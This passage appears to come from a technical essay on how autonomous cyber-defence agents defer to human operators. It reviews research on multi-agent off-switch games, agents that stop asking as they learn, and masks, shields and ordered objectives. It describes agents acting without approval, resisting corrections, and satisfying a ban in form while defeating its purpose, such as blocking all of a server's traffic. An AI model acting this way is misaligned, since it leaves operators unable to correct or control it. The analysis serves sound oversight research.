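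This changes if the defenders may have conflicting interests. In a *harmonic* game, such as rock-paper-scissors, each player's best action depends on what the other does, and no pair of fixed actions is a Nash equilibrium. In the paper's example, with actions X and Y and A's payoff given first, A wants to choose differently from B, and B wants to choose the same as A:

| | B takes X | B takes Y |
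|---|---|---|
| A takes X | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |
| A takes Y | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |

Dable-Heath and colleagues studied agents that are unsure whether they are in this game or a monotone one. Under some beliefs about which game it is in, an agent asks less often as the human becomes more rational, a result the researchers call counterintuitive.

Solving the harmonic game by itself shows how this can happen. When p, the operator's reliability, is between 1/2 and 1, A asks with probability p in equilibrium and otherwise takes X. B asks with probability 2(1 − p) and otherwise takes Y. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.9, A's rate of asking rises from 60% to 90%, while B's falls from 80% to 20%. In an equilibrium where players choose at random, each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between the options it uses. A more reliable operator makes asking more attractive to A, and B's shift towards Y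 cancels this effect.

The model overstates what the operator can achieve in the harmonic game. It gives each defender a payoff of 4 when both ask and the operator is right, but the two payoffs add up to 5 in every outcome of that game, so no decision could give both defenders 4. An operator who had to favour one defender over the other would create a different game, so the counterintuitive region is weak evidence about real networks. Even in this model, both defenders ask if they think the monotone and harmonic games are equally likely and p is above three-quarters.

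### Individual and group corrigibility

Agrawal and colleagues show that agents can fail to ask for human approval even when they share a goal, as defenders on one network usually do. In their multi-agent off-switch game, each agent can act immediately, wait for the human's approval, or switch itself off. The agents all receive the same payoff, but they may hold different beliefs about it.

An agent is *individually corrigible* if, when every other agent is off, it does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and, in every equilibrium without random choices, each agent does at least as well by waiting as by anything else. The group is therefore incorrigible if an agent strictly prefers to act in even one such equilibrium.

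Individual corrigibility guarantees group corrigibility when payoffs are *additive*, meaning that two actions together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone. Let these values be x and y. If both agents wait, the human chooses among four outcomes, worth 0, x, y and x + y. In the softmax model of human error, the probability of each outcome is proportional to e^(value/β), and the four terms add up to

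1 + e^(x/β) + e^(y/β) + e^((x+y)/β) = (1 + e^(x/β)) × (1 + e^(y/β)).

Because the sum splits into a product, the human in effect decides about each action separately. The second agent's choice adds the same amount to the first agent's expected payoff whether the first agent acts, waits or switches off. That amount cancels when the first agent compares its options, so it makes the same choice it would make alone. The proof does not assume normal distributions, and it extends to any number of agents.

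For other payoffs, an agent has to consider what its action would add to the other agent's action. If both actions together are worth f(u₁, u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are their values alone, this *marginal contribution* is

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that when the second agent acts, the first agent waits if and only if its belief about z passes the single-agent test. For bell curves, that test uses the threshold σ²/(2β) from the off-switch game.

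### Isolations that affect each other

The simplest non-additive payoff adds a constant c whenever both agents act, so that z = u₁ + c. Suppose a defender at the water utility expects isolating its server to be worth 0.4 when no other defender acts, with σ = β = 1. This is below the bound of 0.5, so on its own the defender waits for the operator. Now suppose a second defender isolates another server without asking.

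| How the two isolations combine | Shift c | Expected value of also isolating | First defender's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 0.40 | Waits for the operator |
| Together they close the attacker's last route | +0.15 | 0.55 | Isolates without asking |
| Together they cut off a server and its backup | −1 | −0.60 | Leaves its server running without asking |

In the second row, the defender isolates its server without approval despite a 29% chance that this is harmful. If both defenders are in this position, each does best to act when the other acts, so the group is incorrigible even though each would have waited if it were the only defender. In the third row, the defender avoids disruption, but the operator never gets to consider an isolation that has a 27% chance of being worthwhile.

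The defender in the second row would lose less than 0.02 by waiting, so even a small bonus for waiting would change its choice. Agrawal and colleagues suggest such incentives, along with architectures that make payoffs approximately additive. A utility could move towards additive payoffs by giving one defender responsibility for both a server and its backup, since that defender would then decide on both isolations together.

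Agrawal and colleagues call the additive result "knife-edge" because slight departures from additivity break the general guarantee. A particular defender may still tolerate much larger departures. If its expected payoff from isolation were 0.1 instead of 0.4, for example, it would keep waiting until the shift exceeded 0.4. Agrawal and colleagues also report finding the failure across many kinds of combined payoff, but they leave most of those plots to an extended version.

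The failure occurs only if the operator can make mistakes. With a perfect operator, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, however the actions combine. But mistakes may be hard to avoid when there are several defenders. If five defenders wait at once, the operator must choose among 32 combinations of approvals and refusals. When payoffs are additive, the operator can judge each request separately. But if the requests are to isolate a server and its backup, approving both may stop the pumps, even though each isolation looks sensible on its own.

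### Two advertising campaigns

The main example in Agrawal and colleagues' paper is about marketing. Two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a manager can stop either campaign if its agent waits. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, so the joint payoff is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, again with σ = β = 1. The expected payoffs are below, with agent 1's first.

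| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other campaign is scrapped, each agent expects a payoff of 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so each prefers to wait and is individually corrigible. But if both wait, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, which raises its expected payoff from 0.03 to 0.10. The only equilibrium without random choices is for both to launch, and each agent's expected payoff is lower there than if both waited.

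If an agent waits, the manager may run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. The agent can prevent this by launching its own campaign. Defenders could reason the same way if each trusted its own assessment of an attack and doubted the others', perhaps because each had trained on a different part of the network.

However, the example depends on the agents continuing to disagree. Each knows that the other expects its campaign to fail, but this doesn't make it less confident. Defenders that shared their evidence would probably disagree less. The model also rules out communication, which Agrawal and colleagues say could help agents agree to wait, although an agent might misrepresent its intentions.

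### A crisis between two nations

An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues uses a cyber-defence example instead of the advertising one. Two nations each have an AI system that responds to cyber threats, and both systems detect an attack on a weakness in the world's submarine cables. Each system can act at once, wait for its own government, or switch off. Acting first protects a nation's own infrastructure, but if both systems act, their responses conflict. Waiting lets the governments coordinate.

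| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| System 1 waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| System 1 is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

Each system would wait if the other were off, since 5 is more than 4. The game has two equilibria without random choices: both systems wait and receive 6, or both act and receive 3. In the equilibrium where both act, a system that switched to waiting would drop from 3 to 2, so the group is incorrigible even though both systems would be better off if both waited.

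Suppose one system thinks the other will wait with probability q and will otherwise act. Then

waiting: 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q

acting: 4q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + q.

Waiting is better when q is more than one-third, so a system that put q at one-half would wait. A system would have to be fairly suspicious for acting to be the better choice. Agrawal and colleagues expect systems to be that suspicious because developers make conservative assumptions about adversaries. Slow governments would also make waiting less attractive. If waiting for an answer lowered the payoff by 1, q would have to be more than two-thirds for waiting to be better.

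Agrawal and colleagues present the crisis as an illustration of their theory, not a direct case of it. They chose the payoffs instead of deriving them from beliefs, and the nations have separate overseers and interests. A water utility that owns all the defenders on its network has an easier problem because it can set them all to wait in the same circumstances. If one defender belongs to an outside contractor, whose rules the utility does not control, the defenders may still face something like the nations' problem.

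### Learning to stop asking

In all these games, the defenders' beliefs are fixed when they choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also left repeated interaction to later work. A defender that learns from its operator's decisions becomes more certain over time, so it has less reason to ask.

Dable-Heath and colleagues expect agents that learn from an imperfect human to settle on a belief about what the human wants and then stop deferring. This is a hypothesis in an appendix on further work, and they ran no learning experiment. It fits their results for monotone games, where agents that are certain of the game do not ask an imperfect human, but in the harmonic game such agents still ask some of the time.

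The threshold from the off-switch game shows how quickly deference could disappear. Suppose β = 1 and a defender estimates the value of isolating a certain server at 2, with a variance of 9. It then receives evidence about that value, such as a review of an earlier incident, and each observation has a noise variance of 9. If the evidence keeps confirming the first estimate, the mean stays at 2 and the variance of the estimate falls to 9/(n + 1) after n observations.

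| Observations | Variance σ² | Bound σ²/(2β) | Chance that isolation does more harm than good | Defender's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 25% | Waits |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 17% | Waits |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 12% | Isolates without asking |

Several defenders would stop asking even sooner if they pooled what they learned. The last row of the table would already apply to two defenders with one observation each. Clark notes that alternative sources of information can weaken an agent's reason to defer, and other defenders are one such source.

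The calculation treats the value of isolation as a fixed quantity that the defender can learn. The defender can learn some things this way, such as how much an hour without the pumps matters, but whether tonight's alert is an attack is a new question each time. If every incident brings fresh uncertainty with a variance of at least 4, the bound never falls below 2, and this defender keeps asking however much it has learned. Loss of deference is therefore a greater danger when the operator mainly contributes knowledge of what the utility values than when the operator can check new facts.

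Once the defender stops asking the operator, it stops receiving answers. If its first two observations were misleading, it might isolate the server needlessly for a long time unless somebody reviewed its actions and fed the results back to it.

Milli and colleagues simulated an agent that also obeys less as it learns. They found that when the human makes more mistakes, the agent eventually gains more from its independence but takes longer to reach that point, because each order is less reliable evidence of what the human wants. An unreliable operator may therefore keep some influence at first and lose more of it later.

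### Limiting how far a defender can learn

The simplest way to preserve deference is to stop the defender from learning after deployment. Dable-Heath and colleagues note that this loses much of the benefit of an adaptive system. They suggest a possible compromise called *regularisation*, which limits how far the agents can move from their initial configuration. They do not work out the details, and they suspect that the right constraint depends heavily on the application.

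In the last example, the constraint would have to preserve the defender's uncertainty. Keeping the variance at 4 or above would hold the bound at 2, so the defender would keep asking. Keeping the mean near 2 would not help, because the mean never changed.

The rule would also make the defender act as if it were more uncertain than its evidence justifies. After 99 consistent observations, the true variance would be only 0.09, and isolation would almost certainly be worth about 2. An operator with β = 1 would still have to answer every question and would refuse isolation about 12% of the time, at an average loss of about 0.24 per question. A utility might accept that loss for its control server but not for hundreds of office laptops.

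An agent can also learn to defer, as happened in the experiments in *The Oversight Game*. The paper's main guarantee requires a *Markov potential game*, in which a single function tracks how much any player gains or loses by changing only its own strategy. Games with a shared reward always qualify.

This is consistent with what Dable-Heath and colleagues expect, because the agents learn different things. In *The Oversight Game*, the policy that proposes actions is frozen, and the agent learns only when to ask the human. It cannot learn to propose safer actions, so the human's corrections remain useful. Dable-Heath and colleagues describe an agent that gradually acquires the knowledge that made the human useful. A utility could freeze its defender's response policy and let the defender learn only when to ask, but the defender would then need human help with the same mistakes indefinitely.

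### When evidence outweighs a correction

Learning can also affect how a defender responds when an operator corrects it without being asked. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes what it calls *belief resistance* in military agents built on language models, where an agent has gathered so much evidence for its own assessment that it resists an operator who contradicts it.

An agent can do this just by applying Bayes' rule. Suppose a defender is 99% sure that an attacker is on the control server, and an operator who is right 90% of the time says there is none. If the defender treats the operator's statement as one more piece of evidence, the odds of an attack fall from 99:1 to 11:1, so it is still 92% sure. With the payoffs in the server example, it prefers to isolate the server whenever it is more than 67% sure, so it will do so despite what the operator said. This is rational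 if the 99% is well founded, but forged alerts can produce the same confidence.

Sahoo also describes *correction absorption*, where an agent formally accepts a correction but changes its plans so that the correction has little effect. At the water utility, an operator might forbid the defender from isolating the control server. The defender could comply but block every connection the server uses, which would still stop the pumps. An operator who checked only whether the defender had acknowledged the order would miss this.

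Sahoo proposes detecting absorption by dividing the change in behaviour that a correction produces by the change the operator intended. A result of 1 means the correction worked fully, and a result near 0 means it had almost no effect. In Sahoo's example, eight drones watch a river crossing while an enemy feeds them false sensor data, and three of them identify a false target. When the commander orders the drones to disregard it, one shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from the target. Its score of 0.4 is below Sahoo's minimum of 0.6 for a moderate correction.

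The commander then orders a *belief reset*, which returns the disputed assessments to a neutral starting point and rebuilds them from sources that people have verified. The drone scores 0.88 on its next test. Sahoo invented the scenario and its numbers to illustrate the scheme, and acknowledges that the measures still need calibrating, so the recovery is not evidence that a reset works.

A reset requires the agent to record which evidence supports each belief. With that record, a utility could remove the effect of one forged alert feed and keep what the defender had learned from other sources. But Sahoo warns that an attacker could fake signs that a reliable source is compromised and trick the operator into erasing accurate knowledge. In the server example, this could lower a justified 99% belief in an attack enough that the defender leaves the server running.

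Several agents can make the problem worse. If one agent is compromised and behaves strangely, others may respond defensively and become harder to correct. Their responses then look suspicious to other agents, and the reaction spreads even though each agent is responding sensibly to what it sees. One compromised defender could lead the others to cut off large parts of the network from one another, including the machines they need to reach the operator. Sahoo recommends that agents report strange behaviour by other agents to a human instead of escalating the response on their own.

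Sahoo would also require an agent to obey an explicit override regardless of its own evidence, unless the order would break a built-in safety constraint. An operator could then keep the control server connected even if the defender estimated a 99% chance of an attack. An intruder with the operator's password could do the same, and Sahoo relies on a separate layer of oversight to detect this.

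## Fixed limits and deference by rule

A defence agent that asks a human only when it expects to gain from the answer will not ask when it is wrongly certain. A forged alert, an unfamiliar maintenance tool or a payoff its designers forgot to include can cause this false certainty. Some designs therefore take the choice away from the agent, either by limiting the actions it can take or by ranking obedience above defending the network.

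### Removing actions from the list

A neural-network policy scores every action and converts the scores into probabilities. Action masking adds a very large negative number to the scores of forbidden actions, which makes their probabilities practically zero.

A permanent mask on the command to isolate the control server makes that command unavailable in every situation, so it needs no model of the network. But it covers only that command, so the defender could still stop the pumps by blocking the server's traffic. A conditional mask forbids an action only in certain circumstances, so it also depends on the defender observing those circumstances correctly.

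Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, used conditional masks on a simulated ship's control system that runs propulsion and chilled water. At each step, the defender could contain, eradicate or recover one component, or wait. With advice from a security expert, they ruled out containing or eradicating anything on a component with no alert, containing a component twice, and eradicating or recovering before containment. The defender also could not recover a critical component that was online, or send a component a new command while an earlier one was running.

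In the hardest setting, a quarter of alerts fail to appear, a quarter of the defender's actions fail, and each clean component has a 3% chance of a false alarm per step. Masking raised the average reward from −2.79 to −0.74, and combining it with training that began on easier versions raised the average to 0.14. A set of hand-written rules averaged −1.90.

These masks are meant to speed up learning, and Wilson and colleagues leave masks that enforce safety-critical limits to future work. Hicks and colleagues also recommend masking mainly for realism and efficient learning. They mention a proposal to write each action's preconditions in a planning language and derive the masks from them.

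The ship masks would make poor safety limits. The rule against containing a component with no alert prevents necessary containment whenever the alert fails to appear. It also permits needless containment after any false alarm, and a clean component has a 78% chance of at least one false alarm over a full 50-step episode. Operators also can't simply lift a mask in an emergency. Wilson and colleagues note that the masks used in training must stay in place afterwards, and a defender that has never tried an action has not learned when to use it.

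### Checking constraints with a solver

An older design checks each proposed action against written requirements while the defender is running. In *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee (2021) combined reinforcement learning with a satisfiability modulo theories solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. If the solver finds no way to carry out a proposed action within the requirements, the defender does not execute it on the network, receives a penalty and proposes another.

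The design was tested on simulated networks of 100 and 200 devices, where the defender switches detectors on and off and wipes suspicious devices. Before each action, the solver checked that the detectors' expected energy use stayed within a limit and that every device had a minimum number of detectors. Losses from wiping healthy devices were also limited, but the defender learns whether a device was compromised only by wiping it. That limit was therefore checked afterwards, and exceeding it led only to a penalty, much like the deduction for a Restore in CAGE.

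The attacker held half the devices, its goal, in fewer than 1% of cases. Checking actions beforehand raised the average reward by between 17% and 70%. Dutta and colleagues claim to guarantee all requirements, but this is too strong because the solver can enforce only what it checks in advance. They also do not report how often the defender exceeded the limit on needless wipes.

The defender can also learn new constraints. If cutting a particular connection always causes an intolerable loss, it learns not to cut it, but only after several similar events. A water utility, for example, would have to lose its pumps several times before the defender learned the rule.

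### Shields and certified defences

A mask or a solver can allow an action that breaks no rule now but lets the attacker force a violation a few moves later. A *shield* also blocks these actions. To build one, designers model the network as a game in which defender and attacker take turns, and mark every position that already breaks the safety rule. They then work backwards, marking positions where the attacker is to move and has at least one move into the marked set, and positions where the defender is to move and every move leads into it. They repeat this until there are no more positions to mark. The unmarked positions form the *winning region*, where the defender can keep to the rule indefinitely. The shield is a table of the defender's moves that stay inside this region. If the starting position lies outside it, the defender has no strategy in the model that guarantees the rule is kept.

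Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, use this method to certify, before deployment, whether a network can be defended. Their model has a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. The safety rule requires that the database and backup server are never both compromised or destroyed, and that at least three machines remain in operation. The attacker can spread between linked machines and, at most twice, choose a destructive action that takes a compromised machine offline.

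The model has 150,000 positions, of which 100,000 break the rule from the start. The original network and four variants all received a certificate. Hsain and Almuhammadi then had a defender and an attacker learn against each other inside each winning region, and measured the average share of machines that stayed clean:

| Network or rule | Winning positions | Clean machines |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with 6 links | 23,730 | 53.9% |
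| 13 links instead of 6 | 23,310 | 22.7% |
| Forgotten VPN link removed | 23,858 | 80.7% |
| No limit on destructive actions | 20,526 | 47.5% |
| Only two machines must stay in operation | 33,966 | 77.9% |

A certified network can therefore leave its defender with only one clean machine out of five. The rule also counts an isolated database as safe. Once the attacker has used both destructive actions, the shield would accept a position where the attacker holds the gateway, web server and workstation, and the defender has isolated the other two machines. Compromised machines count as in operation, so this position still has three operating machines.

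If the model of the attacker is wrong and the attacker takes a third destructive action from the same position, two machines would be left running. This would break the rule even though the defender had stayed within its shield throughout. Designers can drop the assumed limit on the attacker's destructive actions and this network still receives its certificate, but the stricter shield leaves the defender an average of 46% of its actions, down from 72%.

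The guarantee also requires every action to have a known result and the defender to know the exact status of every machine. One of the five possible statuses is "compromised, defender unaware", which a real defender could not look up in the table because it would not know the machine was compromised. Each added machine also multiplies the number of positions by five, so the 13 machines of CAGE 2 would produce about 59 billion positions under the same rules.

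*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the need for an exact model by estimating from samples how likely each action is to lead to each result. It then requires the agent to be safe enough under the worst probabilities consistent with those samples. The safety guarantee holds with high confidence, and the agent's performance improves as samples accumulate. However, an attacker who changes tactics can make the old samples misleading.

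*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and Platzer, 2025) describes a shield whose safety model depends on what the agent currently knows. A utility could use such a shield to permit isolation when the tanks are full and forbid it when they are nearly empty, provided someone had included the tank level in the safety model.

### Objectives in a fixed order

Another approach keeps the full list of actions but changes what the defender tries to achieve. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five objectives, in this order:

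| Objective | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for the human, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the agent leaves the off switch as likely to work as before, negative otherwise |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | 0 if nothing the designers track changes, down to −1 |
| Task | The ordinary payoff |

The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the objectives ranked above it. Suppose the weights are 100, 60, 40, 30 and 1, and task payoffs lie between −6 and 6. Waiting earns 200 more points for deference than acting does. Acting can earn at most 80 + 30 + 12 = 122 more points for truthfulness, low impact and the task combined, so the agent waits.

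Nayebi proves that in a single round, if the gaps between the weights are large enough, the agent's best policy is always to wait, preserve the off switch and send only true messages. This holds regardless of how unreliable the human is or how the two sides' information differs. The result avoids the problem in the partially observable off-switch game, where a better-informed human could make the agent less willing to wait. But a defender built this way would also defer to an intruder using the operator's account, which loses 1.8 points on average in the server example.

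Under the truthfulness objective, an agent that sends no message scores +1 because it has told no lies. A defender could therefore satisfy the objective while withholding the alerts the operator needs, so designers would have to require reports separately.

### Impact measured from a belief

For low impact, Nayebi adapts an existing measure called *attainable utility preservation* to agents that do not know the true state. Designers choose some quantities to track, each between 0 and 1, such as whether the off switch can be reached or whether the power supply is working. The defender starts from its current belief and predicts two new ones, the first for the next step if it does nothing and the second for the next step after its action and any human reply. With k tracked quantities u₁ to uₖ,

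impact = (1/k) × Σ |E[uᵢ after doing nothing] − E[uᵢ after acting]|.

Suppose the utility tracks only whether the pumps are running, and the defender estimates a 70% chance that an attacker is on the control server. Isolating the server would stop the pumps, but blocking the attacker's outside address would keep them running.

| | Attacker has a 40% chance of stopping the pumps | Attacker is certain to stop the pumps |
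|---|---|---|
| Chance that the pumps run if the defender does nothing | 72% | 30% |
| Impact of isolating the server | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Impact of the block that saves the pumps | 0.28 | 0.70 |

The formula uses absolute differences, so a rescue counts as impact. In the second column, saving the pumps has more than twice the impact of stopping them. Measuring both directions discourages an agent from acquiring extra options or control, but it also makes doing nothing count as the safest choice, even when the attacker is about to stop the plant.

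Waiting for the operator does not solve this. In Nayebi's multi-round game, the defender chooses which action to propose, and it can propose doing nothing. That proposal scores the same on deference as proposing the block, but the block has an impact, and low impact ranks above the task. The defender would therefore propose doing nothing while the attacker shut down the pumps.

### What the theorems assume about error

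A real defender would have to learn these objectives and would learn them imperfectly. Nayebi's second theorem bounds the probability of failure in a single round by

C × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. Failure means acting without approval, switching itself off, lying, or having any impact on a tracked quantity. By that definition, an isolation that the operator has approved is also a failure if it stops the pumps.

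With the weights above, C is about 0.37 if any impact that occurs measures at least 0.5. To keep the bound on failure at 1%, a defender that planned perfectly would need a learned score within 0.007 points of the true one. The abstract describes the error as mean-squared, but the theorem limits the largest error in any possible history. A defender with a small average error in training could still have a large error in a rare attack.

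The third theorem extends the result to many rounds, but as printed in the workshop paper it gives no useful bound for a defender that makes hundreds of decisions. It requires three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later rewards and M is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest payoff. One margin is always smaller than the weight on low impact, while M is more than 4.5 times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1, which means a reward one step later counts for less than a tenth of its value. The policy-shaping study by Mujtaba and colleagues used γ = 0.99. The bound also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round, which exceeds a billion after ten rounds when γ is below 0.1.

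Obeying the operator does not guarantee a good outcome either. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the conditions for corrigibility and still do harm on average. To rule this out, Nayebi assumes that the human stops every action whose expected payoff is worse than that of shutdown, and that shutdown has an expected value of at least zero. The first assumption would fail if night staff missed alerts, and the second could fail if an attacker could stop the plant while the agent was shut down.

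An attacker might also rewrite the defender. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every altered agent, whether it will ever break the rules. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible. Such a check would help a utility test a defender before a shift, but it would not cover what the defender did later.

### Priorities chosen by the operator

The adaptive policy shaping that Mujtaba and colleagues tested in CAGE 2 has no ordered objectives and never requires the defender to wait. The operator chooses only a priority and its weight α, and the probability of each action becomes

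(1 − α) × probability under the original policy + α × probability under the second policy.

The second policy favours actions whose predicted result is closest to the best available for the chosen priority. Confidentiality covers the authentication and database servers, integrity covers the authentication and front-end servers, and availability covers all three. The adaptive version sets α to 1 when the defender observes an attack affecting a relevant server, and to 0 otherwise.

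Mujtaba and colleagues compared this rule with the original defender, fixed values of α, retraining with a bonus, and a defender that only monitors. The table gives average results on 16 machines against an attacker that moves through the network looking for the three servers. Damage is a weighted measure of successful attacks on those servers, with the most weight on confidentiality.

| Defender | Reward, confidentiality chosen | Damage | Reward, availability chosen | Damage |
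|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | −3,199 | 0.61 | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Original policy | −588 | 0.61 | −588 | 0.61 |
| Equal mix (α = 0.5) | −991 | 0.29 | −1,947 | 0.15 |
| Second policy alone (α = 1) | −3,648 | 0.27 | −5,492 | 0.09 |
| Retrained with a large bonus | −723 | 0.27 | −1,146 | 0.01 |
| Adaptive rule | −970 | 0.28 | −1,842 | 0.08 |

On this small network, retraining protected the three servers at least as well as the adaptive rule and lost less of the original reward. But the adaptive rule lets the operator change priorities immediately, and it loses very little when the attacker ignores the three servers. With confidentiality as the priority, it scored −731 against such an attacker, compared with −729 for the original policy and −2,964 for the second policy alone.

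On 46 machines with availability chosen, retraining largely failed, with damage of 0.48 compared with 0.08 for the adaptive rule. But the adaptive defender's reward fell to −11,206, worse than the −8,343 for monitoring alone. Mujtaba and colleagues describe the adaptive method as a balanced solution, which fits their confidentiality results better than this availability result. No operators took part in the experiments, and the researchers leave learning from human feedback to future work.

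Policy shaping also cannot enforce a limit. If the original policy has an 80% chance of isolating a server, an equal mix still isolates it at least 40% of the time. An operator who never wants the control server isolated needs a mask or an approval rule.

### Four designs on the control server

The table compares four designs using the server example. The first forbids isolation. The second requires the operator's approval for it and treats silence as refusal. The third never asks the operator but deducts 2 points for the impact of isolating, so the defender isolates only when it is more than 83% sure of an attack. The fourth lets the defender choose whether to ask, as in the adversary game. We assume that the operator is right 90% of the time unless the table gives another figure, that the defender knows how reliable and available the operator is, and that waiting does no harm. The payoffs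 shown are real averages, without the deduction for impact.

| Situation | Isolation forbidden | Approval required | Impact penalty | Voluntary question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of an attacker | 0.6 | 2.88 | 0.6 | 2.88 |
| The same, but the operator guesses | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| The same, but nobody answers | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Defender is rightly 99% sure of an attack | 0.02 | 3.58 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
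| Defender is 99% sure, but the true chance is 10% | 1.8 | 1.44 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| 70% chance of an attacker who will stop the plant | −13.4 | 1.48 | 1.0 | 1.48 |
| The same, but nobody answers | −13.4 | −13.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the last two rows, leaving an attacker on the server is worth −20 instead of 0.

Fixed rules do best when the defender is wrongly certain. The voluntary question fails in that case because the defender sees no reason to ask, although its operator would usually have caught the mistake. The voluntary question does better when the operator is unreliable or absent, because a defender that knows this can act alone. The impact penalty never beats the voluntary question in this table. It would help mainly when the defender is moderately but wrongly suspicious and has nobody reliable to ask.

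Forbidding the defender to isolate the server is reasonable only if leaving the server connected is tolerable. When the attacker can stop the plant, that rule loses 13.4 points on average, and requiring approval loses the same amount on a night when nobody answers. The utility could reduce the loss by letting the defender take a lesser measure without approval, such as blocking the outside address.

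If an attacker takes over the defender, a rule inside the defender's software may no longer apply. Separate network equipment could still block any command to isolate the control server that lacked a signed approval, whatever the defender had calculated.

The utility might also add an exception that lets the defender isolate the server if nobody replies in time and the defender estimates that an attack on the plant is more likely than not. With a 70% chance of an attacker, the exception would apply and raise the worst result for required approval from −13.4 to 1.0. But it would make safety depend on the defender's estimate again. An attacker who could forge alerts and block the operator's reply could use the exception to stop the pumps.
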